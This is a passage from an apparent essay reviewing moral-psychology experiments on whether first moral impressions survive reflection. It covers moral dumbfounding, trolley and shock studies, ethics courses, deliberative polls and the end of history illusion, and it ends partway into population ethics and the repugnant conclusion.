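The experiment does cast doubt on people's memories of their own reactions. People need those memories to know how often their first reactions to lies and broken promises have lasted. If they can adopt the opposite of an answer they gave minutes ago, they can probably also mistake their present view for their reaction of ten years ago, and conclude that their first impressions last longer than they do.

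False feedback may also change what people later think. Taya, Gupta and colleagues note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that people sometimes like an option more after an experimenter tricks them into believing they chose it. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of the reversed moral opinions would have lasted if they had not told participants about the trick.

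### Which principles people can state

A person can better predict what she would judge after reflection if she knows what her first impression depends on. If she objects to pushing the man off the footbridge only because the killer touches him, she can ask whether touching matters that much. Cushman, Young and Hauser examined how often people can identify the principle behind their verdicts in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006).

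They wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one story, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge to slow a runaway boxcar. In another, Evan drops the man by pulling a lever, so the two differ only in physical contact. In a third, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man in front of it. Evan needs the man's body to stop the boxcar, while for Dennis the death is a side effect. Other pairs compared causing a death with failing to prevent one.

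The researchers analyzed the ratings of 332 visitors to a website. On average, participants judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by contact worse than harm without it. The differences were statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs of stories. The researchers then showed participants, side by side, some of the pairs they had rated in line with one of these principles and asked them to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. The categories below can overlap.

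| Response | Act or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient explanation | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit their ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Was unsure how to explain the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a slip, or assumed facts that were not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

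The middle column concerns the doctrine of double effect. Participants' ratings followed it, but in two-thirds of their explanations they stated neither the doctrine nor anything else that would account for those ratings. Cushman and colleagues infer that the doctrine influences judgment mostly without people's awareness.

Part of this may be noise. In five of the six pairs that tested the doctrine, the average difference in ratings was half a point or less on a seven-point scale, and individual ratings of such stories can easily vary by more than that. Some participants must have rated the two stories differently by accident, and those who said they had clicked the wrong button may have been right. Cushman and colleagues found that the three principles still differed after they adjusted for the size of the difference in ratings, though the adjustment is rough because there were only 18 pairs.

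Participants who did state a principle may not have used it when they made their ratings, because they could have found it afterwards by comparing the two stories. Cushman and colleagues think this happened with contact. Many participants saw that contact was the difference but didn't think it should matter. One wrote of having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

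That participant gave up a first impression after seeing what had caused it, so the impression was a poor predictor of the participant's later judgment. The case is less clear when a person can't identify the cause of her impression. If someone explained the doctrine of double effect to her, she might find it arbitrary and drop her verdict, or she might recognize it as what she had meant all along. Her inability to state the doctrine herself doesn't show which of these would happen.

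### Holding a verdict after the reasons run out

Jonathan Haidt argued more boldly that reasons matter little to moral judgment. In 2000 he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, a sister and brother, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once while on vacation. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged the students' objections by pointing out, for instance, that nobody had been harmed. At the start 80% of the students condemned the act, and 68% still did at the end, although many could no longer give a reason. Haidt uses the term "moral dumbfounding" for stubbornly maintaining a moral judgment, with some puzzlement, after running out of reasons for it.

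*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the study's other tasks. One story involved cannibalism. The experimenter also invited the students to drink juice into which he had dipped a sterilized cockroach, and to sign away their souls. For comparison, they judged a man who has to steal to save his wife's life, a case where the experimenters expected them to reason. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page on a moral psychology course site, Haidt and Björklund later reported that giving people a second mental task made dumbfounding more common but did not change their verdicts. One would expect this if people find most of their reasons after reaching a verdict.

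The original dumbfounding study was influential but small, and it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that it was the only evidence for dumbfounding for almost two decades.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students had reasons all along and that the interviewer had ruled them out. The story stipulates that nobody is harmed, but readers may not believe it. Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that the relationship would be unaffected and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

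The researchers then interviewed another 28 students in much the same way as Haidt's team. Of these, 21 condemned the act, and none changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. But they withdrew most of their reasons, endorsing two of five listed reasons on average before the challenge and 0.3 afterwards. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they showed Haidt's signs of being dumbfounded. Yet moments later all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 admitted that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

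Some also had reasons that did not depend on anyone being harmed. Ten had said that incest breaks a moral rule, and seven of them still said they were dumbfounded after hearing that nobody was hurt.

For their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reasons for their moral judgment. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the act. The researchers interviewed these four about the inconsistency. One changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth changed nothing and could not resolve the conflict. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, which is not significantly more than zero.

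This figure may understate how common dumbfounding is, because 39 of the 53 people could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they said. Of the other 14, four counted as dumbfounded before the interviews and one did afterwards. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, add that the interviews put those four under social pressure to be consistent, though Royzman and colleagues had blamed social pressure for causing dumbfounding.

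McHugh and colleagues mainly object that people may endorse a reason without having based their judgment on it. If someone suggests that the siblings' relationship might suffer, a student who condemned them on instinct will probably agree. The researchers therefore counted a reason as the basis for a judgment only if the participant both endorsed it and mentioned it unprompted, and in a second study only if the participant applied it consistently to other situations. Few participants applied the harm reason consistently, and many of the rest admitted they had no reason for their verdict.

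It is fair to ask for more than a ticked box, but the stricter test could miss reasons that people did use. Cushman and colleagues found that people's ratings can follow a principle that most of them can't put into words, so someone who doesn't mention a consideration unprompted may still have judged by it. Whether an unstated consideration counts as a person's reason is partly a question of definition, which may be why the two sides have trouble settling their dispute with experiments. McHugh and colleagues accept that dumbfounding may be less common than early reports suggested. They think it occurs when people have learned to classify something as wrong without ever discussing why, which is common with taboos.

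Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that people may condemn Julie and Mark for risking harm. The interviewer's challenge would not have rebutted this reason, because a reader can accept that no harm followed and still think it was wrong to take the risk. A drunk driver who gets home safely has likewise done something wrong, because he might have killed someone. In a version of the story about first cousins, participants who saw a greater risk of harm judged the act more wrong (a correlation of 0.64). In a second experiment, judgments of wrongness correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61), and people might also see risk in the act *because* they think it wrong. But participants judged such acts more severely when Stanley and colleagues drew their attention to harm that could have occurred,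 so the risk apparently did influence some verdicts.

These explanations lead to different predictions about whether someone will keep her verdict after reflection. If she condemns the siblings because she expects harm, then learning for certain that there was none might change her mind. Royzman's last study offers tentative support for this. Of the 14 students who saw no harm and thought that only harm could make such an act wrong, 29% condemned it, compared with 82% of the other 39. (The students answered the questions about harm and norms four weeks after giving their verdict, so some may have chosen beliefs to fit it.) If she condemns the siblings for the risk they took, or for breaking a rule, the same information should not change her verdict. If she has no reasons at all, her verdict could be unusually durable, since there would be no reasons for an argument to refute. In the original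 interviews, approval rose by only 12 percentage points after the students lost the argument.

### Imagined choices and real ones

People can know what they think is right and still be wrong about what they will do. Researchers often treat judgment and prediction as the same question, asking participants whether they *would* push the man in order to learn whether participants think they should.

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, compared imagined choices with real ones. They gave each of 20 participants £20 and told them that another person was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. On each trial, a participant could pay part of £1 to weaken the shock or the full £1 to cancel it. Afterwards a random multiplier would increase any money left, to as much as £200. The participants had met the other person and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched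 what they believed was live video of the person's hand reacting to each shock. The supposed victim worked for the experimenters, who had recorded the videos beforehand.

Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, while those who made the choice for real kept £12.52. Everyone who made the real choice kept some of the money, compared with 7% of those who imagined it. Few people seem to expect this. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted that participants would be kinder when the shocks were real.

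The gap is very large, but the two groups answered slightly different questions. People who read the short description had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it at the other person's expense. The reported average and standard deviation are exactly what would result if two of the 26 kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. Participants in the real version could compromise, and on average they paid about 37 pence per shock. Some of those who said they would give up the £20 might have preferred a compromise if they had been offered one.

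FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more detailed versions in which the money and the shocks were still imaginary. The more closely a version resembled the real situation, the more money people said they would keep. In the closest one, 15 participants met the other person, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 trials. They kept about as much imaginary money as the first group had kept in real money, although comparing groups this small might not reveal a moderate difference.

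FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute the original gap mainly to the pull of real money. Their follow-up makes this hard to accept as the whole explanation, because nobody in the closest version could gain any money. Those participants may have predicted more honestly how they would give in to temptation once they could picture the situation. They may also have learned that the shocks were fairly mild, since people rated the sample shock at only about 3 out of 10 for pain. Someone who reads "painful electric shocks" might imagine something much worse, so a person who pays less to prevent them after learning how mild they are has not necessarily become more selfish.

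Other experiments have found people less generous than they expect to be. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale. The students guessed that 56% of their fellow students would, but 83% said they would themselves. When the sale came, 43% bought one. The students were fairly accurate about other people and much too optimistic about themselves, which suggests that they knew how people behave but did not think it applied to them.

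People sometimes behave better than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave some students a mathematics test on a computer that made it easy to cheat. Students who only predicted what they would do in that situation expected to cheat more than the test-takers did. The test-takers were also more physically aroused, and the researchers think that people who merely imagine cheating underestimate the emotions that would hold them back. People therefore can't correct their predictions simply by assuming that they will behave worse than they imagine.

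### Mice instead of workmen

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, came closest to a real trolley problem. They showed each participant two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five a very painful but harmless shock, and the participant could press a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know this when they decided. Of those who faced the real choice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read about it said they would. The share who chose not to press it was about twice as high in the hypothetical case.

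The participants' answers to ordinary trolley-style dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses trolley answers to predict conduct, but it is less surprising given that the dilemmas were about killing people. Someone who thinks that nobody may kill one person to save five could easily accept a brief shock to one mouse to spare five. The result also depends on a single yes-or-no choice in which most people did the same thing, which leaves little variation to predict. McHugh and colleagues cite an experiment by Dickinson and Masclet in which answers to trolley dilemmas did predict how people behaved in a game where they could destroy real money.

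In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) staged a trolley-like choice in the laboratory and asked people to judge decisions that someone else was really making. In a companion experiment with imagined cases, they moved the trolley problem to a more familiar setting, and the usual difference between judgments about agents in different roles reversed. So if people's answers to trolley problems differ from their real choices, part of the difference may come from the change of setting rather than from having to act.

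### Acting against one's own judgment

Suppose a woman thinks that she should spend the £20 to spare a stranger pain, predicts that she will, and then keeps £12. Her prediction was wrong, but her judgment about what she should do may have been right, and she may still have held it while keeping the money. Philosophers call this weakness of will: acting against one's own judgment of what one should do. Her conduct is then good evidence about her self-control but very weak evidence of what she would conclude after reflection. Yudkowsky's Fred is an extreme example. He plans to kill Steve but would be horrified at the plan if he hated Steve less, so what he does in a rage is a poor basis for extrapolating his volition.

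Participants in the study by FeldmanHall and colleagues said what they would do with the money, not what a person *ought* to do. A gap as wide as the one the study found between answers and actions could therefore arise even if no participant's answer contained a moral mistake.

But anyone could cite weakness of will to defend any verdict against any amount of contrary behavior. Weakness of will requires a temptation, and the mouse experiment offered no obvious one. Participants gained nothing by pressing the button, and anyone too squeamish or timid to do what they thought right would have left it alone. Yet more people pressed it in the real experiment than said they would when they only read about it. Perhaps seeing five mice about to suffer changed what participants thought was right. Or perhaps those who only read about the experiment already thought that pressing the button was right,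 but wrongly expected that they would be unable to do it.

Researchers could try to find out by asking participants afterwards what they should have done. A woman who kept the money but says she should have paid probably gave in to temptation. If she says the shocks were too mild to be worth £20, she may have revised her judgment after learning more. She may also be making up a justification on the spot, perhaps sincerely, as people in the park did when they explained opinions they had never marked.

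## Whether reflection changes the verdict, and whether people foresee it

Someone who is wrong about how she will act may still be right about what she would think after reflection. To find out, we need to know how reflection affects verdicts. With more time, a person may work out more on her own. She may also learn from an argument that she had missed a consideration, or from a fact that she had misunderstood the situation. Experimenters have tried giving people time, arguments and facts, but often more than one at a time.

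They also need a comparison group, because verdicts change even when nobody tries to change them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people no arguments at all, and 14% of their verdicts still reversed within about a week. Suppose that a share *R* of verdicts reverse among people who read arguments and a share *q* reverse among people who don't. If the arguments change a share *r* of people's underlying views, and random wavering affects everyone equally, then

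$$R=r(1-q)+(1-r)q,\qquad r=\frac{R-q}{1-2q}.$$

With a reversal rate of 20% after the arguments and 14% without them, the arguments changed only about 8% of the underlying views. Reporting the 20% alone would make reflection look more than twice as powerful as it was.

### More time and more effort

Some philosophers dismiss experiments on intuitions on the grounds that participants answer hastily, while philosophers rely on considered judgments. This is called the reflection defense. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested it in *On Second Thought*, with five online experiments and about 1,800 people. They made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised others double pay for the right answer, told others they would have to explain their answers, and gave others a math puzzle first to encourage analytical thinking.

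None of their cases is moral. In one, the question is whether a woman knows the time if she reads it off a stopped clock that happens to be right. The others concern a nervous student who hesitantly gives the correct date of a queen's death, a film executive who doesn't care how a profitable policy affects the quality of his films, and the reference of the name "Gödel". Philosophers largely agree about all four, but many non-philosophers disagree with them.

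Kneer and colleagues made 18 comparisons with a control group and saw signs that a prompt influenced answers in two, both in one experiment on the clock case. In both, answers moved away from the philosophers' consensus, but only the promise of money had a statistically significant effect on its own (p = 0.004, against 0.15 for the warning about explanations). If none of the prompts had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong in 18 independent comparisons would be about 7%. In an earlier, smaller experiment on the same case, both prompts had seemed to move answers the other way, so chance is a plausible explanation. People who took longer without being prompted answered no differently, and a preference for analytical thinking made no consistent difference.

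These are good grounds for doubting that a minute's extra thought moves many people in one direction. But each participant answered only once, so equal shares in the two groups could hide changes in opposite directions that cancel out. A minute is also very little time for reflection. Antti Kauppinen, whom Kneer and colleagues quote, thinks that careful judgment requires a dialogue in which someone varies the examples and draws out their implications. Kneer and colleagues accept that such reflection might change people's answers, but say its defenders must specify exactly what it involves and show that philosophers do it when they judge cases.

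Results for moral cases are less consistent. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had people solve puzzles with tempting wrong answers before judging moral dilemmas. These participants gave more utilitarian answers than people who judged the dilemmas first, as one would expect from Greene's account of slow reasoning. However, FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, both as failures. In the more recent one, participants who saw the puzzles first were no more utilitarian than the others. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's work, asking philosophers to reflect did not noticeably reduce the effect of order on their judgments.

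Thinking about one's reasons may even move a judgment in a different direction. Ng, Luke and Gawronski, who studied this in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, note that if reasons are mere afterthoughts, thinking about them should make little difference to a judgment. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that it made participants' answers depend more on moral rules but no more on consequences. A forecaster therefore can't assume that reflection will bring her closer to approving of the footbridge push, since it might strengthen her objection.

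### Reading arguments

In their other experiment, Paxton and colleagues gave participants the story of the siblings who have sex once and an argument that the siblings did nothing wrong. Some participants read a strong argument, that people evolved disgust at incest because it produced unhealthy children, which is not a risk when the couple use contraception. Others read a weak one, that the act adds to the love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only among participants who had to wait before answering. If it holds, this result would show that people need time to be persuaded by an argument.

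*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Herec, Sykora and colleagues, 2022) reports two preregistered replications of the experiment with Czech students. Other researchers cite these replications as evidence that intuition drives moral judgment, so the original pattern is not reliable. Even in the original experiment, participants gave no verdict before they read the argument, so we can't tell from group averages how many people the argument led to abandon a first impression.

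In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues had participants choose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, reasons against it or both, and then choose again. Most participants kept their original choice whatever they read. They were more likely to switch after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small.

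*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) used the same procedure with 3,001 people on five public issues, some of them moral. Participants rated either eight reasons for one side or eight for each side. Of the 1,000 who read both sides, 85 (8.5%) changed their position. Of the 2,001 who read only one side, 208 did. Even if all 208 had read reasons against their initial position, they would be only about a fifth of the people in that group who read such reasons.

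| Issue | Changed position, all participants | Support before and after reading both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the gold standard | 18% | 51.5% and 44.6% |
| Fracking | 11% | 30.2% and 29.2% |
| Standardized tests in schools | 8% | 47.6% and 46.7% |
| Animal testing | 7% | 62.6% and 64.3% |
| Drone strikes abroad | 5% | 74.3% and 72.8% |

Reading both sides moved overall support by more than two percentage points only on the gold standard, which is probably the issue on which most people had the least settled opinion.

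The 8.5% rate of change is lower than the 14% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found after a week with no intervention. People who chose a few minutes earlier can remember their choice and may want to look consistent, so the lower rate doesn't show that reading reasons stabilizes opinions. The comparison mostly shows that change within one session and change over a week are different quantities, and it would be a mistake to treat 91.5% agreement as the accuracy of first impressions.

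Stanley and colleagues attribute the resistance to bias. Participants rated the reasons for and against a position on a nine-point scale. Supporters rated the reasons for it higher, relative to the reasons against it, than opponents did, by about 3.6 points, so on average each side favored its own reasons by roughly 1.8 points. People who said that no reasons had influenced their initial choice showed a somewhat smaller but still clear bias of about 1.4 points. Those who changed their minds showed none.

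A more charitable reading is that people rate a reason highly because it describes what they were already responding to. Cushman and colleagues found that people's verdicts often follow principles they can't put into words. Someone who opposes animal testing on a gut feeling may already care a great deal about animal pain without having thought of it as a reason. If so, she will naturally give a high rating to the reason that animals suffer in laboratories, and her rating will be no more biased than her original feeling. Experimenters could test this by having some people rate the reasons before taking a position. If committing to a position skews the ratings, these people should rate the reasons more evenly and end up with a different mix of positions.

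People who kept their position often became more confident of it after reading both sides. Selection would produce some of this pattern, because the readers whose confidence fell furthest switched positions, and leaving them out raises the average among those who remain. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested whether unwelcome information strengthens the opinion it contradicts. In three large survey experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, they found no evidence that it does.

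Byrd points out in *Is Reflective Reasoning Supposed To Change My Mind?* that a verdict can also stay the same while the reasons for it change. The woman who objects to the footbridge push might begin with revulsion and end with a principle against using people's bodies. An experimenter who recorded only "wrong" before and "wrong" after would conclude that reflection had done nothing. Her first impression did correctly predict her later verdict, but the experimenter would miss how her reasons changed over the year.

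### When a case defeats a principle

Reflection may also change a principle while leaving the verdict on a case alone. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked people how far they agreed that, when lives are at stake, one should always do whatever saves the most. Most people agree strongly, but participants agreed less if they had just judged the transplant case, where nearly everyone condemns killing one person to save others with their organs.

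Those participants agreed with the principle less than a control group did, by 0.79 of a standard deviation at first and 0.59 about six hours later. In a second experiment, a randomly chosen member of the control group had an 82% chance of agreeing more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had read the transplant case, and an 80% chance after the delay. The chance would be 50% if the case had made no difference. Horne and colleagues also asked some people about the principle only after the delay, to see whether they would revise it without an immediate prompt. The chance for that group was 67%, so they apparently did revise it, though perhaps less than the people who were asked immediately.

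Only about a third of participants came back for the later session, which left 67 people in the first experiment and 117 in the second. Six hours is also a short time over which to test whether a moral belief lasts. A more basic problem is that participants may have come to understand the wording differently. Someone who agrees that we should save the most lives by "whatever means necessary" may be thinking of breaking down doors, and may withdraw her agreement when she reads about the surgeon and realizes that killing is a means too. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people could read the statement in a weaker sense, although they think the strong reading is plausible.

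Taken at face value, the result supports using first impressions to predict what people will judge after reflection. When their impression of the case conflicted with the general principle, people revised the principle. Huemer, who trusts intuitions about cases less than more abstract ones, would often keep the principle instead. However, almost everyone condemns the surgeon, and people might be more likely to keep a principle that conflicts with a verdict they hold less firmly, such as a verdict on the switch case.

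### A semester of ethics

Several minutes of reading fall well short of the idealised conditions philosophers have in mind, and a university course comes somewhat closer. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues followed 137 students through an introductory course in moral philosophy at Princeton and compared them with 62 who weren't taking it (*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, 2023). At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated the morality of twelve practices that the course covered, including eating meat, abortion, euthanasia and spending on luxuries.

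The philosophy students' ratings changed by 0.26 points more than the control group's on a seven-point scale. The students were also more likely to cross the midpoint and less likely to give the same rating twice. Their views shifted most on meat and luxury spending, where the class began in broad agreement and ended up divided. Their views on abortion barely changed. The last measurement came at the end of the semester, so it isn't known how many of the changes lasted through the summer.

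The students chose their own courses, so the groups might have differed in ways that made the philosophy students readier to change their views. Oktar and colleagues compared the groups' open-mindedness, thinking styles and initial views and found no systematic differences, which is reassuring but not as good as random assignment.

They argue that the course worked mainly by leading students to trust their intuitions less. Students who came to rely less on intuition for a particular judgment changed that judgment more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident without changing more. This resembles Singer's hope that people will drop a reaction once they doubt where it came from. But the association is tiny. A one-point fall in reliance on intuition went with just 0.04 points of extra change, so even a fall from "entirely" to "not at all" would correspond to about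 a quarter of a point. The association was stronger among students who had relied heavily on intuition at the start. Changing a judgment could also lower the reported reliance on intuition, since a student who has just abandoned her old view of meat is likely to describe her new one as less intuitive.

Oktar and colleagues also ran a more direct test by trying to reduce the philosophy students' trust in intuition. They asked half of the students to reflect each week on how intuition can bias people, and the other half to reflect on that week's material. The exercise made almost no detectable difference, though it may have been too weak or the sample too small.

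In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article on its topic, could watch a related video, and discussed the issue for 50 minutes. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charitable giving group.

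As with framing effects, that 14-point gap is the minimum share of students whose answer the class affected, apart from sampling error. The share of the meat group's larger purchases at campus restaurants that contained meat also fell, from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards, while the control group's stayed at 52%. This change is harder to dismiss as students telling their teachers what they wanted to hear. The researchers can't say which part of the class was responsible, and any student who first learned there how farms treat chickens gained new information as well as an argument.

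### Facts and discussion

Deliberative polls combine facts and discussion on a larger scale. Organizers survey a sample of citizens, then survey them again after they have met to read briefing material, question experts and talk in moderated groups. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues report a poll in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend on five national issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending.

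Many opinions changed, and those of the two parties generally moved closer together. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%, so at least two in five must have changed their answer by the end of the weekend. The effect was far larger than the one Stanley and colleagues found with written reasons, and it occurred on an issue where people supposedly have fixed views.

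Some of the difference may come from learning the facts. Someone who backs a policy because she misunderstands what it would involve is like Alfred with his robot puppy, and one good briefing can change her mind. Some may also come from spending two days in friendly conversation with people who disagree. A participant may have heard better arguments, or she may have become reluctant to offend the others. Separating the effect of the briefing from the effect of the conversation would require groups that receive the same briefing but never meet.

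Trolley cases leave few facts to learn, so it matters whether people in deliberative polls and ethics classes change their minds mainly because of new facts or because of arguments. If facts are the main cause, first impressions of invented cases should survive reflection better than first impressions of public policy. If arguments are the main cause, the lack of facts to learn gives no reason to expect this.

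### Do people expect to change?

A person who often changes her mind can still forecast well if she knows that she does. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) reported in *The End of History Illusion* that people underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. For values, participants rated how important things like success, security and pleasure were to them, then rated them again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later.

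At every age, people remembered more change over the past decade than they predicted for the next one. For example, 30-year-olds typically expected to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people think they have now become who they will always be.

The comparison depends on memory, which the clipboard experiment gave reason to doubt. If people exaggerated how different they used to be, the gap could appear even if their predictions were accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this with an existing survey that had measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart. The measured changes looked more like the remembered ones than the predicted ones, though the survey check didn't cover values.

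A subtler problem is that a sensible forecast of one's future answer can look like a forecast of no change. Suppose a woman rates security at 4 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it 2 or 6 in ten years. If she must give a single number, 4 is the best guess by most standards. An experimenter who subtracts her present answer from her predicted one will record an expected change of 0, although she is certain she will move by two points. The mistake would be in the calculation, since her answer is what van Fraassen's reflection principle requires of someone who doesn't know which way she will go. This problem doesn't arise when she reports past change, because she knows which way she went. So wherever researchers calculate predicted change from predicted answers, some gap between reported past change and predicted future change should appear even among people who understand themselves perfectly.

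To avoid this, researchers can ask people directly how *likely* a change is, or how large it will be in either direction. They may well still find that people underestimate change, since Epley and Dunning's students forecast other people's purchases of daffodils much better than their own. If moral verdicts are similar, it would help a person to ask how often people in her position change their minds, and to start from that figure.

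People's values can also change over ten years without any reflection. Someone may come to value success less because she has had children or lost a job, whether or not she ever considered an argument about it. If she learned that she underestimates how much ordinary life will change her values, she still wouldn't know whether she underestimates how much reflection would change them.

### Asking for the forecast

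None of the studies of reflection described here reports asking participants beforehand what they expected to conclude. A direct test would need to ask this, and could run roughly as follows.

1. Most participants judge several moral cases and state the probability that they will give the same verdict after studying the main arguments. Some give a verdict but no forecast, in case forecasting makes people stubborn. Others give neither, in case the verdict does.
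2. The experimenters assign everyone at random to wait, to think and write alone, to read relevant facts, or to read arguments. Half of those who read arguments get them in the reverse order.
3. Everyone judges the cases at the end of this period and again a month later, without seeing their earlier answers.
4. The experimenters compare each forecast with what happened.

For the last step they could use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the verdict stayed the same and 0 if it changed. Lower scores are better. Suppose people keep 70% of their verdicts. Someone who always forecasts 70% will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone overconfident enough to always forecast 90% will average 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as someone who always forecasts 50%.

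The group that only waits provides *q*, the rate of random reversals, which the formula at the start of this section uses to estimate how many underlying views the arguments changed. Comparing the two orders of argument would help to identify cases that have no single considered verdict. In those cases, a wrong forecast may be due more to the assigned reading than to the forecaster's judgment.

Such an experiment would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 14% to 24% on one case. Getting them to reflect seriously enough would be harder than recruiting them, since few people will study trolley problems for a year for a small payment. University courses solve much of that problem. Oktar and colleagues already had students who rated twelve practices, spent a semester on the best arguments they could find, and rated the practices again.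 If the researchers had also asked each student in the first week how likely she was to change sides, their study would have tested whether people foresee their reversals.

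## Whether unfamiliarity and low confidence mark the weak impressions

People who don't know how often their verdicts change could still look for signs that a particular verdict is weak. Greene and Machery think one such sign is the strangeness of the case. Another might be the person's lack of confidence. These signs can conflict, because some of the strangest cases in ethics produce very confident impressions.

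### More people than anyone can picture

A well-known example comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people exist. Let 100 units stand for an extremely happy life, 1 for a life barely worth living, and 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Population A has 10 billion people at 100 units each, which totals 1 trillion. Population Z has 2 trillion people at 1 unit each, which totals 2 trillion. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare must say that Z is better. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in 1984. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. Many people feel strongly that this is false.

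Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, quotes John Broome's reason for distrusting intuitions about very large numbers of people. Broome wrote that even the best philosophers cannot get an intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, because "these numbers are beyond intuition". He compared philosophers to bridge builders, who could judge a log by eye after long experience with wood but needed theory once they began to work in steel and concrete.

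Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the repugnant conclusion and offers several explanations of why it seems false. One is that a promise of a billion years of some pleasure would hardly excite people more than a promise of a million years. Another is that people underestimate what small quantities add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but Huemer expects most people to guess less than a hundred feet.

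Readers may also be asking themselves which population they would rather live in, which ignores how many people each one contains. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who also accepts the conclusion, suggests that they compare a certainty of living in Z with a small chance of living in A and a large chance of ceasing to exist. With the figures above, A has only 0.5% as many people as Z, so the chance of living in A would be 0.5%. A 0.5% chance of 100 units is worth 0.5 units on average, less than the certain 1 unit in Z.

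Low-quality lives are hard to picture as well. Huemer points out that a reader could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2, and much smaller mistakes would matter here. If she pictures each life in Z at 0.4 units instead of 1, Z's total falls from 2 trillion to 0.8 trillion, which is less than A's. The same error about each life in A would barely change A's total.

All this gives people reason to doubt their impression that A is better, but it doesn't establish that Z is. For that, Huemer adapts an argument of Parfit's that places a third population between the other two:

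| Population | People and welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million |

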